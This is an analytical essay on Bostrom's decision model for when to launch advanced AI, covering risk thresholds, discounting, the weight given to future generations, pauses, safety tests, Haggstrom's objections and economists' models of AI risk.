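With no discounting and equal quality of life, developers should launch advanced AI when the risk has fallen to about 19%. By then about a fifth of the people now alive will have died. The average person can still expect about 910 more years, compared with 700 if developers launch at once and 40 if they never do.

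Bostrom's recommended wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 90% a year, the wait is less than two years. Waits become very long only when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly.

### Why impatience can speed up a launch

Discounting always delays the launch if life after it is no better than life now, but can bring the launch forward if life after it is much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement.

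Suppose 9.4 years have passed, the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and people are considering waiting one more year. They would gain a year of ordinary life and a slightly safer launch. But some of them would die before the launch, and the rest would wait longer for its benefits. The table gives these gains and losses in years of ordinary life, so the extra year counts as 1.

| | Value of life after a launch | Gain from waiting a year | Cost of waiting a year |
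|---|---|---|---|
| δ of 0, equal quality | 1,400 | 1 + 27.5 | 28.5 |
| δ of 3%, equal quality | 32.6 | 1 + 0.6 | 1.5 |
| δ of 3%, double quality | 65.1 | 1 + 1.3 | 2.9 |

Without discounting, waiting another year gains as much as it loses, so this is the moment to launch. A δ of 3% shrinks the value of life after a launch, but the next year of ordinary life still counts as 1. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if life after the launch is only as good as life before it, but if it is twice as good, postponing it loses more than the extra year adds.

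From the formula for p*, discounting brings the launch forward only if

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

Later life has to be at least 23% better than life now when the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times as good when it falls by only 1%. Bostrom's tables also show that if an 80% risk falls by 1% a year and later life is twice as good, raising δ from 1.5% to 5% extends the best wait from 22 years to 31. Impatience for a better life therefore leads to an earlier launch only when safety is improving fairly quickly.

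### The people left out

Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are so high mainly because they give no weight to people who aren't yet born. A low weight on later years can't be the reason, because discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

We can add those people to the calculation. Let W be the number of years of life they will have for each person now alive, after applying whatever weight we think they deserve. Assume for now that they will have these years whether or not developers launch superintelligence, unless a launch kills everyone. Launching is then better than never launching if

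(1 − x)(1,400 + W) > 40 + W

which means that x has to be below 1,360/(1,400 + W). The limit falls to 57% if W is 1,000, 12% if it is 10,000 and 0.14% if it is a million.

A W of a million isn't excessive. If 10^14 future people will live for 70 years each, that comes to 875,000 years of future life for each of the eight billion people now alive, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.16%. If the future people have a weight of 1/500, the lowest that Mogensen finds plausible, W falls to 1,750 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 43%.

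Counting later people also makes a much longer wait worthwhile. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 15 when W is 1,000, and to about 91 when W is a million. Under Bostrom's mortality assumption, about nine in ten of the people now alive would die before a launch 91 years away. A planner who accepts that wait is asking them to give up their chance of a very long life for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

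A planner might instead discount years of life at the same rate for people alive now and people born later. Suppose 100 million people are born each year for ever and live for 70 years each, unless a launch kills everyone. The acceptable risks are then as follows.

| δ | Highest acceptable risk, counting only people now alive | Counting later people too |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44% | 32% |
| 1% | 69% | 41% |
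| 0.1% | 93% | 38% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 97% | 1.5% |

When later people count, reducing δ first raises the limit on acceptable risk and then lowers it. Reducing δ from 3% to 1% mainly gives more weight to the long lives that people now alive might have. At much lower rates, later people together have so much weight that almost no gain to the living can justify the risk that later people never exist.

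A δ of just 0.1% therefore permits a 38% risk of killing everyone, if the only alternative is never to launch. Such a small rate permits so large a risk because it applies for ever. Someone who finds that risk unacceptable has to set δ much lower, give up a constant rate, or value survival for reasons that this calculation leaves out.

### If AI would also prevent other disasters

The calculation assumed that a successful launch wouldn't affect how many people will live later. But Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shares human aims could help prevent wars, counter new biological weapons and make humanity safer overall.

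Let W₀ be the value of W without a launch, and W₁ its value after a successful one. The highest acceptable risk is then

1 − (40 + W₀)/(1,400 + W₁)

Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year from causes other than AI. It can then expect to last another thousand years, so with 100 million births a year and 70-year lives, W₀ is 875. If superintelligence leaves this yearly chance unchanged, the acceptable risk from AI is 60%. If superintelligence cuts the chance to 0.01%, W₁ is ten times W₀ and the acceptable risk rises to 91%. If it doubles the chance, perhaps by making weapons easier to build, the acceptable risk falls to 50%.

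So people who care a great deal about later generations might also accept a high risk if the only alternative were never to launch. They would usually be much more patient about the timing, though. As long as births make up for ordinary deaths, the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. Bostrom's summary of earlier research includes a simple model by Binder (2021) of this choice. If only humanity's survival counts, and its yearly chance of dying out from other causes is h, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

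h / (h + r)

With an h of 0.1% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the permitted risk is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, humanity should wait about 38 years. With an h of 1%, it should wait about 17 years, still longer than the 9.4-year wait that is best for people now alive.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile when it makes humanity more likely to survive. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that time. Provided humanity survived the delay, it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than one percentage point. Bostrom's conclusions in 2003 and 2026 differ so much largely because he counts different people in each argument.

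### The old and the young

Even among people now alive, the best launch date differs from person to person. We can apply Bostrom's formula to individuals by replacing the average of 40 years left to live with the number each person has left. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that nobody discounts. A woman of eighty with eight years left should want developers to launch immediately, because she may well die while waiting for the risk to fall. A child with seventy years left should want them to wait about 14 years.

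People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off would probably favour an earlier launch. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

The result depends on what makes somebody badly off. Some people think that a complete life lasts about seventy years and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the old have already had most of what life can give, while the young could still lose it, so the launch should come much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects long lives seem less attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might prevent.

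He also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. In one version, doubling the discounted length and quality of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. If δ is 3%, the later life is twice as good, and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. Launching then would still carry about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### When a pause does the most good

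Researchers will probably learn more about making a superintelligence safe once they have a system they can study. Bostrom therefore also considers a model in which safety improves slowly while developers are building the system, quickly for a while after they finish it, and then slowly again.

In one example, developers will have a system ready to deploy in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. A risk of 50% today is about 39% when the system is ready. The best time to launch is 1.3 years later, when the risk is 20%.

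In Bostrom's model, developers should skip the first five years if they can, but still pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would then launch five years earlier, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%.

Six percentage points of extra risk may be worth accepting for people now alive if it brings the new medicine five years sooner. But it is far too much for anyone who also gives weight to 10^14 later people, because it means losing six trillion of those lives in expectation. The advice to hurry therefore depends on leaving those people out, as well as on guesses about when safety research makes most progress.

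Other ways of extending life would also weaken the case for hurrying. In another of Bostrom's examples, the system is already available, the starting risk is 50%, and the best pause is again 1.3 years at a δ of 3%. If other medical advances had already lowered mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years. With the same advances and a δ of 1.5%, it would be almost 15 years. People who expect to live for centuries anyway have less reason to hurry, unless they are impatient.

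He also adds safety tests, which let developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In the example with five years of preparation, if the starting risk is unknown, tests extend the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

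### Caveats and objections

Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody can choose a launch date for the whole world, and a badly designed pause might leave people in more danger. It could push AI development into secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making AI progress dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

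He thinks a leading company could avoid many of these problems by using some of its lead over competitors to pause and make its system safer. The pause would end when another company caught up. But when he wrote, he thought any lead was only a few months, much shorter than most of the waits in his tables.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people now alive and their own well-being. Many living people, including Haggstrom by his own account, care about what happens to humanity after their deaths. Bostrom's discussion of concern for others doesn't cover this, because it includes only concern for other living people. A woman who would give up ten years of her life to make sure humanity continues doesn't benefit from a policy that adds a few years to her life expectancy by putting humanity at risk.

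This objection applies even if only the interests of the living count, because it doesn't require unborn people to have claims of their own. It gives no exact figure for W, since people disagree about how much they would sacrifice. The surveys of concern for future generations suggest that W is above zero for many people.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take a risk this large. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons normally ask for their patients' consent. A majority vote wouldn't represent later people or the minority who refuse, but it would at least stop a few companies from deciding alone that 1,400 years is worth the risk.

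His other complaint is that Bostrom can make a strong case for hurrying and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. This seems partly fair, because Bostrom offers a practical slogan and says surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a reader could easily take both as advice. But Bostrom states in the title that the paper concerns existing people, and philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept.

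Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, which raises a further problem. Suppose a launch is certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. People would then live another 42 years on average, two more than if nobody launches. Under the simple model, a launch that is certain to kill nearly eight billion people is therefore better than no launch, as is one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

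Most people would find the certain massacre monstrous. If they find the gamble easier to accept, that may be because they picture everybody surviving. But for anyone who cares about later generations, the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to rebuild.

### What economists' models add

In Bostrom's analysis, the main benefit of advanced AI is extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner has to decide how long to keep using it. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and the planner will accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

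A simplified now-or-never version shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth five times what a person spends in that year, and AI would make everyone richer without extending their lives. In the table, η again measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

| AI makes everyone | Highest acceptable risk if η is 1 | If η is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as rich | 32% | 15% |
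| 1,000 times as rich | 58% | 17% |

If η is 2, the benefit of more wealth soon shrinks to almost nothing, and no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 17%. If AI also raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk for people who become ten times as rich would rise from 15% to 58%. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to bring longer lives.

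Bostrom cites an earlier paper by Jones that helps explain why rich societies spend so much on safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them, but an extra year of life remains valuable. Faster growth can therefore make people more willing to pay for protection from the dangers that growth creates.

None of these models implies that people should do nothing about a risk because it is below the acceptable limit. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, each percentage point of risk takes 14 years off the average person's life expectancy, more than a third of the 40 years they can now expect. A patient might agree to an operation with a 20% chance of killing her and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could reduce that chance to 10%.

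Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of people now alive already justify heavy spending on safety. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in a 2025 paper. Suppose a country of 60 million people values preventing a death at £2 million, and a safety programme would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme would save 60,000 people in that country in expectation, so the government should be willing to spend up to £120 billion on it.

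That figure excludes people abroad and people born later. Discounting barely affects it if the danger is close, since a δ of 1% reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe ten years from now by only about a tenth. A government can therefore pay for this programme without settling how much distant people matter, but it needs to settle that before deciding whether to spend much more than £120 billion or to delay a technology that could save many people now alive.

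### The calls to slow down

Haggstrom worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead with AI development. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that progress needed to slow.

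Even someone who counts only people now alive could support delaying advanced AI, depending on how risky it is and how much a delay would reduce the risk. Assuming no discounting and equal quality of life, a delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 19% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. The threshold falls to about 3.4% if safety work halves the risk each year, and rises to 69% if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year. Giving weight to later people lowers all three thresholds.
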